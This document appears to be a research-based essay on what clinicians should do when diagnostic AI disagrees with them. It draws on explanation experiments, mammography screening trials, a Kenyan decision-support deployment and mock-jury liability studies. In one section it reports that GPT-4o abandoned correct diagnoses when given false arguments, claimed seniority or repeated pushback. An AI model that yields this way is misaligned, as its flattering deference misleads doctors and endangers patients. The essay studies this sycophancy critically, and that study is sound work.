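An unfamiliar image is a better reason to discount the program's 0.9. A classifier can report only the diseases on its list, so it may return 0.9 for melanoma even if the man has a condition that isn't on the list. Developers can add a check that flags images unlike those in the training set. If the check flags this photograph because of poor lighting, she can take another. If it flags the lesion itself, she should give the 0.9 little weight, but she shouldn't just go back to her own 0.1. The lesion may be unusual for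 her too, in which case she has reason to doubt both diagnoses and do a biopsy.

A heat map can do more to undermine the program's diagnosis than to support it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the map highlights the lesion in 95% of cases where the program is right and in 85% of cases where it is wrong. A highlighted lesion is then only weak evidence that the program is right. A map that highlights something else, such as a ruler or a hair, is three times as common when the program is wrong (15% versus 5%), so it should move the clinician back toward her own diagnosis.

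Even that inference assumes the map is accurate. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, warns that some maps change substantially after small changes to the image, while others highlight broad regions instead of precise structures. It concludes that nobody should treat an explanation as proof that a model is reliable.

An AI system's written reasons are more useful if they mention something the clinician can check. Suppose a language model diagnoses melanoma and cites an irregular blue-grey patch at the lower edge of the lesion. The clinician can look again. If she finds a patch she had missed, she has new evidence for melanoma, whether or not the patch led the model to its answer. If there is no patch, she should discount the diagnosis.

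Vaguer reasons should move her much less. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model's explanations rarely contained invented signs but often cited criteria that the lesion met only in part. For example, when a classifier mislabelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, the language model's explanation supported the mistake by citing a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Many harmless moles are slightly uneven, so this is weak evidence. Such reasons may still sound convincing. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, despite significant errors in the explanations.

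### Did explanations help people recognise wrong advice?

If an explanation is useful in the way just described, clinicians should follow more of the system's correct advice and less of its incorrect advice. If it only makes the system more persuasive, they will follow more of both. Most experiments have found the second pattern or results that can't be distinguished from it.

Jabbour and colleagues gave a systematically biased model's predictions to clinicians who were diagnosing acute respiratory failure. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that the study had 457 participants, that accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the biased predictions came with explanations, and that the explanations didn't help clinicians recognise the bias. *AI Consilium* makes clearer that the biased predictions reduced accuracy and that visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect, so the 9.1-point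 fall doesn't measure harm done by the explanations.

In another experiment, 220 American physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The advice was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the assistant had named.

When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a typical X-ray. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The boxes therefore led physicians to follow correct advice more often but didn't help them reject wrong advice. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Every physician saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either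 is better than none.

Xu and colleagues did include a group without explanations. They asked 623 people with no medical training to judge whether photographs showed melanomas or harmless moles, and gave each person AI advice that was right for 10 of 12 photographs. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
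| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Also a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Also similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Also a language model's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that most increased participants' accuracy when the AI was right also most reduced it when the AI was wrong. The language model's reasons still gave the best overall result, because the AI was usually right. With gains and losses of this size, adding the reasons helps if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Participants given the reasons followed the advice more often but did not become better at judging it, and their accuracy increased even when dermatologists rated the explanations as poor.

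Xu and colleagues report that experienced primary care physicians were more resistant to wrong AI advice. In a harder test, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs, and the language model's explanations helped the experienced ones whether or not the AI was right. However, the physicians' first diagnosis without help was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. The two groups also did different tasks, so experience may not explain the whole difference between them. In both groups, people who saw the AI's answer before giving their own did worse when the AI was wrong.

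*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes a study of clinicians that suggests why explanations fail to expose mistakes. Many participants didn't notice when two explanations emphasised opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some said the model must know something they didn't.

Explanations may work better if they use the signs that specialists look for. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with advice and explanations. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The averages don't show whether the gain came from rejecting more wrong advice or accepting more right advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier experiment, found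 that such explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. If the system is usually right, greater trust could raise accuracy without any improvement in judgement.

The best evidence that written reasons help comes from the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, which compared different ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the AI, while lists of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. LMU Klinikum (2026), a hospital involved in the research, says that the steps let doctors see and assess the AI's assumptions. This explanation is plausible, but GPT-4 wasn't wrong on exactly the same cases in each format, so better advice may explain part of the gain.

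### Displaying the system's confidence

A confidence score can help clinicians recognise wrong advice only if it is usually lower when the advice is wrong. In the chest X-ray experiment, the researchers chose the displayed confidence at random between 65% and 94%, so the best response was to ignore it. They found no clear effect on physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. But when the advice was right, the boxes seemed to help radiologists only when the displayed confidence was low, and other physicians only when it was high. The boxes were also more precise at high confidence, which may explain some of this pattern.

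The 12 dermatologists who classified photographs of moles saw a real classifier's confidence. This was useful for judging when the classifier was wrong, but they still adopted its wrong answers almost as often as its right ones. Telling them how often the classifier had been right at each level of confidence would probably have helped.

Direct information about accuracy has had a clearer benefit. In the 2026 trial, physicians scored higher when they saw accuracy ratings for ChatGPT-5.1's advice. Where such ratings are available and reliable, they give a doctor the information she most needs, which she would otherwise have to infer from a heat map or a paragraph of reasons.

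### Arguing with a language model

A doctor who disagrees with a language model can say so and see whether it changes its diagnosis. If a human colleague changes his mind after hearing her reasons, that is some evidence that she is right. Zhu and colleagues' experiments show how far this is also true of a model.

In one study, models responded to a clinician's rank as well as her reasons. When GPT-4o disagreed with a clinician, it adopted the clinician's answer in 2.0% of cases if the clinician was described as a medical student and 12.8% if described as a specialist. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern, and Qwen3.7-plus a weaker one. GPT-4o also followed physicians from the United States more often than physicians from Cameroon.

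A claimed track record had a larger effect. When the researchers told GPT-4o that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases and that it had been wrong, it corrected 59.1% of its wrong answers but abandoned 12.0% of its right ones. Giving weight to a good record is reasonable, but the model could not check whether this one was real.

Giving reasons had the strongest effect. After GPT-4o answered, the researchers told it that it was wrong, with or without an argument for another answer. The valid arguments came from the question bank, and GPT-4o wrote the false ones.

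| What the clinician added | GPT-4o corrected a wrong answer | GPT-4o gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No argument or rank | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| Rank only | 28.3% | 3.8% |
| Argument only | 93.5% | 31.2% |
| Argument and rank | 97.8% | 38.7% |

These figures suggest how much a doctor can learn from arguing with a model. Suppose she thinks she and the model are equally likely to be right. If she gives her reasons and the model adopts her diagnosis, her confidence should rise from 0.5 to about 0.75, because models do this about three times as often when the doctor is right. If the model keeps its diagnosis, her confidence should fall to about 0.09. The 0.09 figure is very uncertain because it depends on only six cases in which GPT-4o rejected a valid argument. A doctor's honest mistake may also be more or less persuasive than an argument written on request.

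If the clinician also mentions her rank, the model's agreement is slightly weaker evidence for her diagnosis, and should raise her confidence only to about 0.72. Agreement that comes only on her fifth objection is weaker still, and gives her little reason to think she was right. When the researchers simply repeated their disagreement for ten turns, GPT-4o abandoned a right answer at some point in 22.7% of cases, although it often returned to it later.

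She should also get the model's diagnosis before she reveals her own, by entering only her findings, such as the lesion's texture and history. When GPT-4o received a case with a specialist's wrong answer, it gave the same wrong answer 16.7% of the time, compared with 5.9% when the answer came from a medical student. If a senior doctor states a wrong diagnosis first, the model is therefore more likely to agree with her than with a student who makes the same mistake.

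*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* goes further and argues that developers should stop showing users a model's reasoning. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can make the answer more accurate. But the steps may not match the process that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary written by a smaller model. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the model look like a person thinking. The paper argues that this appearance lets users defer to the model as they would to a person, and that they do so if they also believe it knows more than they do.

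The argument is a good reason not to treat displayed reasoning as a record of how a model reached its diagnosis, but a weaker reason to hide the reasoning from doctors. A dermatologist can check whether a lesion has a blue-grey patch without knowing whether the patch affected the model's answer, and the radiologists in Spitzer's trial did best when they saw the steps. The paper reports no experiment, and it accepts that the effects of explanations depend on the user and the task. Its recommendation is more convincing for patients, who usually can't check the reasons. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, such reasons misled people without medical training more than any other kind of explanation did.

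### What developers have to disclose

A doctor can use most of these facts only if the developer reveals them. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, they will also have to describe how it performs for specific groups of people and give information about its training data. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, these requirements probably won't apply to most diagnostic devices until August 2028. The EU's separate rules for medical devices already require instructions that describe a device's purpose and performance.

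In the United States, a 2024 health department rule required makers of certified electronic health-record software to give users information about any predictive programs they supplied with it. This included details of the training data and of tests for validity and fairness. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals may not be able to rely on the rule to get this information.

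Neither Article 13 nor the American rule specifically requires developers to report how often a system is right when it confidently contradicts a doctor. Developers may not know, because they would need doctors' independent diagnoses and confidence levels as well as the system's results. A hospital can ask for this information before buying a system, but it will probably have to collect the data itself.

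## Disagreements in deployed systems

Breast screening programmes already keep some of the records needed to measure how often an AI system is right when it disagrees with a doctor. In Sweden, Germany and Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and a further discussion settles any disagreement about whether to recall the woman for more tests. Researchers who add an AI system to this routine can record how often doctors act on its warnings and what they find when they do.

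### A flag from software and a flag from a colleague

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital that included 55,581 women. Two radiologists and a commercial AI system each read every mammogram without knowing the other results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as abnormal, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more imaging. During this discussion they could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked. Recalled women had a biopsy if the suspicion of cancer remained after imaging. The radiologists made their initial readings before seeing the AI's results, as doctors do under Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement.

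The radiologists discussed 6,002 women, recalled 1,716 of them and found 269 cancers. The AI alone had flagged 19 of those cancers, and it had marked the right place each time. It had missed 23 others that at least one radiologist had flagged.

A later analysis of the trial compared women's outcomes according to who or what had flagged them. The figures come from *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

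| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

In the first two rows, only one of the three readers flagged the case. The consensus radiologists recalled the woman three times as often when that reader was a radiologist as when it was the AI, but cancer was over six times as common among the women recalled after the AI flagged them. The researchers think this shows that radiologists rely more on each other than on the AI, and that the trial may therefore understate what the AI could contribute.

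The 22% figure doesn't prove this. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 mammograms, and on a second look radiologists find 50 alarming and 950 harmless. If they recall only the 50, their recall rate will be low and a high share of the patients they recall will have cancer, even if they judge the AI's flags by the same standard as flags from their colleagues. The researchers accept that the AI may have flagged signs less obvious to a radiologist.

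Multiplying the two columns gives a better comparison, the share of flagged women who were found to have cancer. It was about 1.0% for women flagged only by the AI and about 0.5% for those flagged only by one radiologist. Based on the cancers found so far, the AI-only flags were about twice as likely to be right, which suggests that the radiologists gave them too little weight.

This doesn't mean the radiologists should have accepted every warning. The trial's totals imply that the AI alone flagged about 1,900 women and that the radiologists recalled 87 of them. Recalling the rest would have more than doubled the number of recalls.

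Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the consensus radiologists were inclined to dismiss these cases because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. Two normal readings are good evidence, but they count for less if radiologists tend to miss the same things.

Radiologists recalled more than half of the women whom two radiologists had independently flagged but the AI had not, and only 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. Among recalled women whom the AI had also flagged, 34.2% had cancer. The lack of an AI flag therefore indicated a lower chance of cancer, though 2.5% may still be high enough to justify another scan.

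### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The German study PRAIM tested a different arrangement, in which a radiologist who reads a mammogram as normal may get an alert to look again. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used software that displayed the AI's results.

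The software tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones, which stays hidden while the radiologist reads. If the radiologist calls one of these examinations normal, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can keep or change the reading. If the reading changes, the case goes to a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

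| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had read the images as normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her reading | 1,077 |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors found breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists changed their reading after 48% of the alerts. They seem to have taken the alerts seriously, since the median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those with no AI result shown. Doctors found cancer after 9% of all alerts, and after 19% of those that led a radiologist to change the reading.

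Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Still, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and ordinary reading 5.7, without more recalls. That difference is consistent with ordinary reading missing most of the 204. The estimate depends on the adjustment, because radiologists chose when to use the software and often used it for examinations it had tagged as normal. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the system.

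Finding a cancer also doesn't always help the patient. Sixty-one of the 204 cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. If it never does, the AI can correctly predict the biopsy result while the woman gains nothing from treatment.

PRAIM also recorded the opposite disagreement, in which a radiologist flagged an examination that the AI had tagged as normal. In the AI-supported group, 8,032 such examinations went to a consensus conference. The conferences recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer. The radiologist's suspicion was therefore correct in about 1 in 400 cases, compared with at least 1 in 11 for AI alerts on examinations that a radiologist had read as normal.

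Those 20 women still had good reason to be glad that someone had disagreed with the software, but future women in their position may have no radiologist to disagree with it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that Vara now has European certification to report clearly normal examinations without a radiologist reading them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that this policy would have cut recalls by 15% compared with ordinary reading and kept nearly all of the gain in cancers found.

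### An alert is not a confident diagnosis

An alert in these trials means only that the AI's score passed a threshold chosen by the developers or researchers. It doesn't show that the AI was sure of cancer, so the trials may not test confident disagreement, even in cases where the radiologist was sure the breast was healthy.

PRAIM's safety net was set to go off for about 1.5% of examinations, and doctors found cancer in about 0.6% of the women. Even a perfect system would therefore have been right in only about four out of ten alerts at that setting. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the earlier study behind PRAIM's design, calls the system confident when its score falls beyond one of two thresholds. Confidence in this sense is a much weaker claim than a 90% chance of cancer.

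The Swedish researchers set the threshold at a score of 53.4 because, on old mammograms, it allowed the AI and one radiologist to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. That score does not mean a 53.4% chance of cancer. Of the 3,162 women whom the AI flagged in the trial, doctors found cancer in 246, or about 8%. AuntMinnie shows two cancers that only the AI had flagged, one with a score of 73 and the other with a score of 54, just above the threshold.

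A radiologist who dismisses an alert may therefore disagree with the system much less than it appears. If she puts the chance of cancer at 1% and the system's record supports 8%, both estimates mean the woman is probably healthy, and the dispute is about whether to recall her. These results are good evidence of how doctors respond to warnings, but they provide little evidence about the 0.8 case. To study that case, researchers would have to report results for the highest scores separately and record how sure the radiologist was.

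### The patients nobody tested

A greater difficulty is that women whose flags the doctors dismissed usually had no further imaging or biopsy, so nobody can say how many of these dismissals were correct.

The published results do not show how well German radiologists distinguished true alerts from false ones. Of the alerts they accepted, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis, but the share of real cancers among the 1,156 alerts they rejected could have been 2% or 19%. At 2%, the radiologists would have missed about 23 cancers and been very good at telling true alerts from false ones, whereas at 19% they would have missed about 220 and done no better than chance.

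Following the women for longer helps because some will develop an interval cancer, one diagnosed between two screening rounds, and others will have a cancer found at the next round. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up of the Swedish women, and Eisemann and colleagues planned to look at rejected alerts after two to three years. Neither team appears to have published those results by October 2026.

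Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms to avoid waiting for follow-up. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up, and replaced the second reader with a Google system. Where the centre's rules called for arbitration, pairs of human readers decided whether to recall the woman, as they would in the clinic. Because these decisions affected nobody's care, the readers may have been more or less cautious than usual.

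Using the AI produced many more disagreements. At the centre that arbitrates only when the two readers differ, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round. The first reader and the AI together had flagged 32.4% of all interval cancers before arbitration, but only 8.8% were still flagged afterward. The Swedish and German studies could not count missed opportunities of this kind.

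However, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue at the marked spot and dismissed the flag judged that spot correctly, and the AI may have been right about the patient only by luck. A later cancer also doesn't prove that there was anything to find earlier, since some tumours grow quickly.

Arbitration also had a large benefit, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. By a rough calculation, it spared about 3,900 women an unnecessary recall but also ruled out recall for about 117 women with a current or future cancer, or about one for every 33 spared. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many of those cancers a recall would have found and how much earlier treatment would have helped.

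The arbitrators had older mammograms to compare in 75.3% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrated cases involving the AI. In about two thirds of these cancers with older mammograms, they said the older images had changed their decision. So extra information, usually a good reason to depart from a system's answer, may sometimes have misled them. But the 93 cases include only mistaken overrulings, so they don't show how often the same comparison led arbitrators to overrule the AI correctly.

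Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing whole screening routines instead of single disagreements. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support was no worse by the trial's standard, but not clearly better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

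This is strong evidence for a hospital deciding whether to adopt such a routine, but it is much less useful to a radiologist responding to an alert, because the trial doesn't show whether the women did better when doctors followed the AI or when they overruled it.

### Radiologists who questioned the output

The screening studies count decisions but don't show how doctors reach them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists at work in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to diagnose breast and lung cancer and to estimate children's bone age from X-rays.

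In all three departments, the tools often contradicted radiologists' first judgements without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly let the results affect their final decisions. They practised what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation", working to relate the tool's result to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and in practice the tools had no influence on their conclusions.

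Clinicians can question a tool's finding even when the tool can't provide an explanation. For example, a radiologist might re-examine a spot the tool marked on a lung scan and consider whether it could be a blood vessel seen end-on. Whatever she concludes, she learns more from the disagreement than she would by looking at the output and moving on.

The study describes how radiologists worked but doesn't measure their accuracy, so it can't show that the engaged department made better diagnoses. The experiments on wrong advice give some reason for caution, because clinicians who are willing to change their minds also give up correct answers. Interrogating the AI's output takes time, and a hospital that buys a tool to speed up its radiologists may not leave them enough time to do more than ignore it.

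### Warnings during a visit

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians while the patient is still in the building. Most of them are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the tool, called AI Consult. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the history or the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews it and returns one of three colours:

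- Green means no concerns.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern. She has to read and acknowledge it, but may then leave her decision as it is.

The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025, and half the clinicians had the tool. For the other half of the clinicians, the model ran in the background without showing its warnings, so the researchers could compare how many visits in each group ended with a red warning unresolved.

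In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as clinicians who never saw them. Penda's staff reviewed the warnings, thought most of them were good, and concluded that clinicians were ignoring sound advice. They found that this was partly because the replies were slow and some clinicians wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

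Penda then sped up the software, appointed colleagues to coach others, and told each clinician how her rate of unresolved warnings compared with her peers'. That rate fell substantially. The share of visits with an initial red result also fell, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians may have learned from earlier warnings.

A lower rate of unresolved warnings shows that clinicians agreed with the model more often, but not that they were right to. The model's output determines whether a change has resolved a warning, and some red warnings were about missing vital signs rather than a disputed diagnosis. A clinician who knows that her managers are comparing her with her colleagues may also change a prescription because that is the easiest way to clear the warning. Grote and Berens raised a similar concern about defensive medicine.

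Ratings by 108 physicians give better evidence that the changes were improvements. The physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with AI Consult, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But they saw only the written record, so if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, a diagnosis could look better supported without being more accurate. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped write it and selected the physicians.

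*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics, measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, seen by 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days in 2.2% of visits with the AI and 2.0% without, according to ReachMD. But epocrates reports that reviewers who didn't know which group a visit belonged to again found more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans with the tool.

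These results don't necessarily conflict. Many illnesses seen in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so a better diagnosis often won't change the outcome within two weeks. The trial also had only about 200 failures in total, too few to detect a modest effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly range from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the AI to 0.8 points more, and accounting for each officer treating many patients makes that range wider.

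Some disagreements clearly mattered. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinician, would have sent a child home if the tool hadn't prompted her to reconsider. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis, and he may need surgery. But stories like this come from warnings that clinicians followed, and a clinician who ignores a correct warning and sends a child home may never learn that the warning was correct.

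To study such cases, researchers need a second examination of patients whether or not the clinician accepts the advice. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient, received a language model's feedback, and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and assessed the plans without knowing which were written before the feedback. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions. A physician can be wrong too, but for these conditions the tests can show whether a health worker was right to reject the model's advice.

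## Surveys and mock juries: who people think should prevail, and who is blamed

Most people in surveys of students, doctors and patients say the doctor's judgement should prevail when a doctor and a diagnostic system disagree. Mock jurors, however, blame a doctor more for the harm that followed if the doctor overruled a system that turned out to be right than if the doctor had no system at all.

### Whose judgement should count

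In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022), McLennan, Meyer and colleagues asked 844 new medical students in Munich what should happen when a physician and a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm disagree about a treatment decision. In a questionnaire about AI on 14 October 2019, the students rated three statements separately on a nine-point scale.

| Statement | Students who agreed |
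|---|---|
| The physician's judgement should be followed | 687 of 833 (82.5%) |
| The algorithm's judgement should be followed | 70 of 833 (8.4%) |
| The patient should choose which to follow | 251 of 823 (30.5%) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because students could agree with more than one statement. At least 94 of them must have agreed both with following the physician and with letting the patient choose. These two views are compatible if the students meant that the physician should recommend a treatment and the patient should accept or refuse it.

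The question was about treatment, where a patient's values matter, so the answers may not apply to diagnostic questions such as whether a lesion is a melanoma. It also omitted the physician's accuracy. A student could reasonably prefer a physician who is right 95% of the time to an algorithm that is right 85% of the time, even though that algorithm could count as accurate. About two thirds of the students said they didn't feel well informed about AI in medicine.

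In *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, Giavina-Bianchi, Amaro and Machado (2024) asked practising physicians at a private hospital in São Paulo whose opinion should prevail if an AI system disagreed with a physician. The physicians gave different answers when the question mentioned relative accuracy. The survey ran from August to October 2022, and about 160 people answered each version.

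| The AI system is | Follow the physician | Follow the AI | Ask for a third opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the physician | 72 | 1 | 86 |
| More accurate than the physician | 29 | 18 | 108 |

Many physicians gave up on the doctor's answer after learning that the AI was more accurate, but few of them switched to the AI's. Most wanted a third opinion, much as Kempt and Nagel recommend. The survey went to 7,457 physicians and only 2.4% responded, so the results may mostly reflect the views of doctors who are particularly interested in AI.

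Patients also want a doctor in charge. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 American adults in November 2025 which arrangement they would trust most if they needed a complex diagnosis. Most (62.8%) chose a doctor relying only on her own expertise. Another 26.7% chose a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then uses AI to confirm it, and 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor reviews. The respondents were a convenience sample, and nearly two thirds were men. None of the options mentioned the doctor and the AI disagreeing, and the word "confirm" suggests that they would agree.

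*Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, a focus group study, raised the possibility of a conflict between doctor and AI. All but three participants would choose a radiology practice that uses AI to investigate a suspected serious disease such as multiple sclerosis, as long as doctors made the final diagnosis. They thought an independent medical assessment was especially important when the attending physician doubted the AI's diagnosis. Only one participant would have trusted the AI and gone ahead with treatment.

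These are opinions about imagined cases, and they don't predict well what doctors do when they receive advice. In the experiments described earlier, clinicians often moved a long way toward the system's answer. This doesn't contradict the surveys, because a doctor who changes her mind after seeing the system's answer is still using her own judgement, and the disagreement has ended. The surveys are mostly about who should have the final say, not how far the doctor should shift toward the system's answer before deciding.

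### Blame for a missed finding

Doctors are divided over who would be responsible for a mistake. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Grote and Berens predicted that clinicians would follow AI systems partly to protect themselves, because people would blame them more for a mistake if they had gone against a system's advice.

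Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested something close to this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist whom a patient or the patient's family was suing. In one version, with 652 participants, the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. In the other, with 682, the radiologist had missed a cancer. The researchers divided each set of participants at random into five groups, so each group had roughly 130 to 136 people. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. The percentages come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

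| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overruling an AI system that had correctly flagged the bleed clearly hurt the radiologist's case. The share siding with the patient was nearly 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed the bleed too, the share was about 6 points lower than with no AI, but that difference could be chance, so the system's agreement didn't clearly protect her. The law may guarantee her power to override the system, and most people may want her to have it, but she can still be blamed for using it.

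In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people often think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", which may partly explain the result. But jurors also learn from a correct flag that the bleed was detectable and that the radiologist had a warning, and both are fair reasons to judge her more harshly.

The figures allow a rough test of the self-protective motive. Participants sided with the patient about 1.5 times as often when the radiologist had missed the bleed against the AI's advice as when both had missed it (72.9% against 50.0%). For the cancer, the ratio was about 1.2. At the ratio of 3 assumed in the earlier illustration of defensive medicine, a clinician protects herself by following the system unless she is more than 75% confident in her own diagnosis. At the ratios in this experiment, the threshold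 is only about 59% for the bleed and 55% for the cancer.

A clinician who is still 80% sure of her own diagnosis after considering the system's answer therefore has no self-protective reason to defer. But a clinician who has given the system's confident disagreement proper weight may be only about 50% sure, in which case a modest difference in blame could decide whether she defers.

The calculation is rough because the experiment covered only missed findings. No participant judged a radiologist who gave up a correct diagnosis to follow the AI, or one who accepted a false alarm and gave a patient unnecessary treatment. A clinician who defers risks both, and jurors might judge these mistakes more harshly than a miss the AI also made.

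### Whether disclosing error rates helps

Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. In the brain-bleed case, learning that half of the AI's flags were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not significantly different from the share without AI. In the cancer case, the share fell only from 78.7% to 73.1%, a drop that could be due to chance in groups of this size.

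Disclosing error rates thus weakens the penalty for overruling the AI, at least in one of the two cases. It reduces the incentive to defer much less, because it also reduces the blame for mistakes that the radiologist and the AI share. With error rates disclosed, participants sided with the patient 1.4 times as often for the bleed when the AI had flagged it as when the AI had missed it too (48.8% against 34.0%), and 1.3 times as often for the cancer. The confidence a radiologist would need before keeping her own diagnosis was legally safer than deferring hardly changes, at about 59% for the bleed and 56% for the cancer.

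The jurors may also have drawn the wrong conclusion from these numbers. If half of the AI's flags are wrong, a flagged patient still has a 50% chance of bleeding in the brain. That is a strong reason to look again before giving a drug that could make the bleeding worse, yet participants treated the figure as an excuse for the radiologist. If only 5% of the flags were false, telling the court the rate might hurt the case of a radiologist who overruled the system, but the experiment didn't test that.

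The 1% error rate for all-clears is also easy to misread. If one scan in a hundred shows a bleed, a program that cleared every scan would have the same error rate. A court would learn more from how often the system had been right when it disagreed with radiologists.

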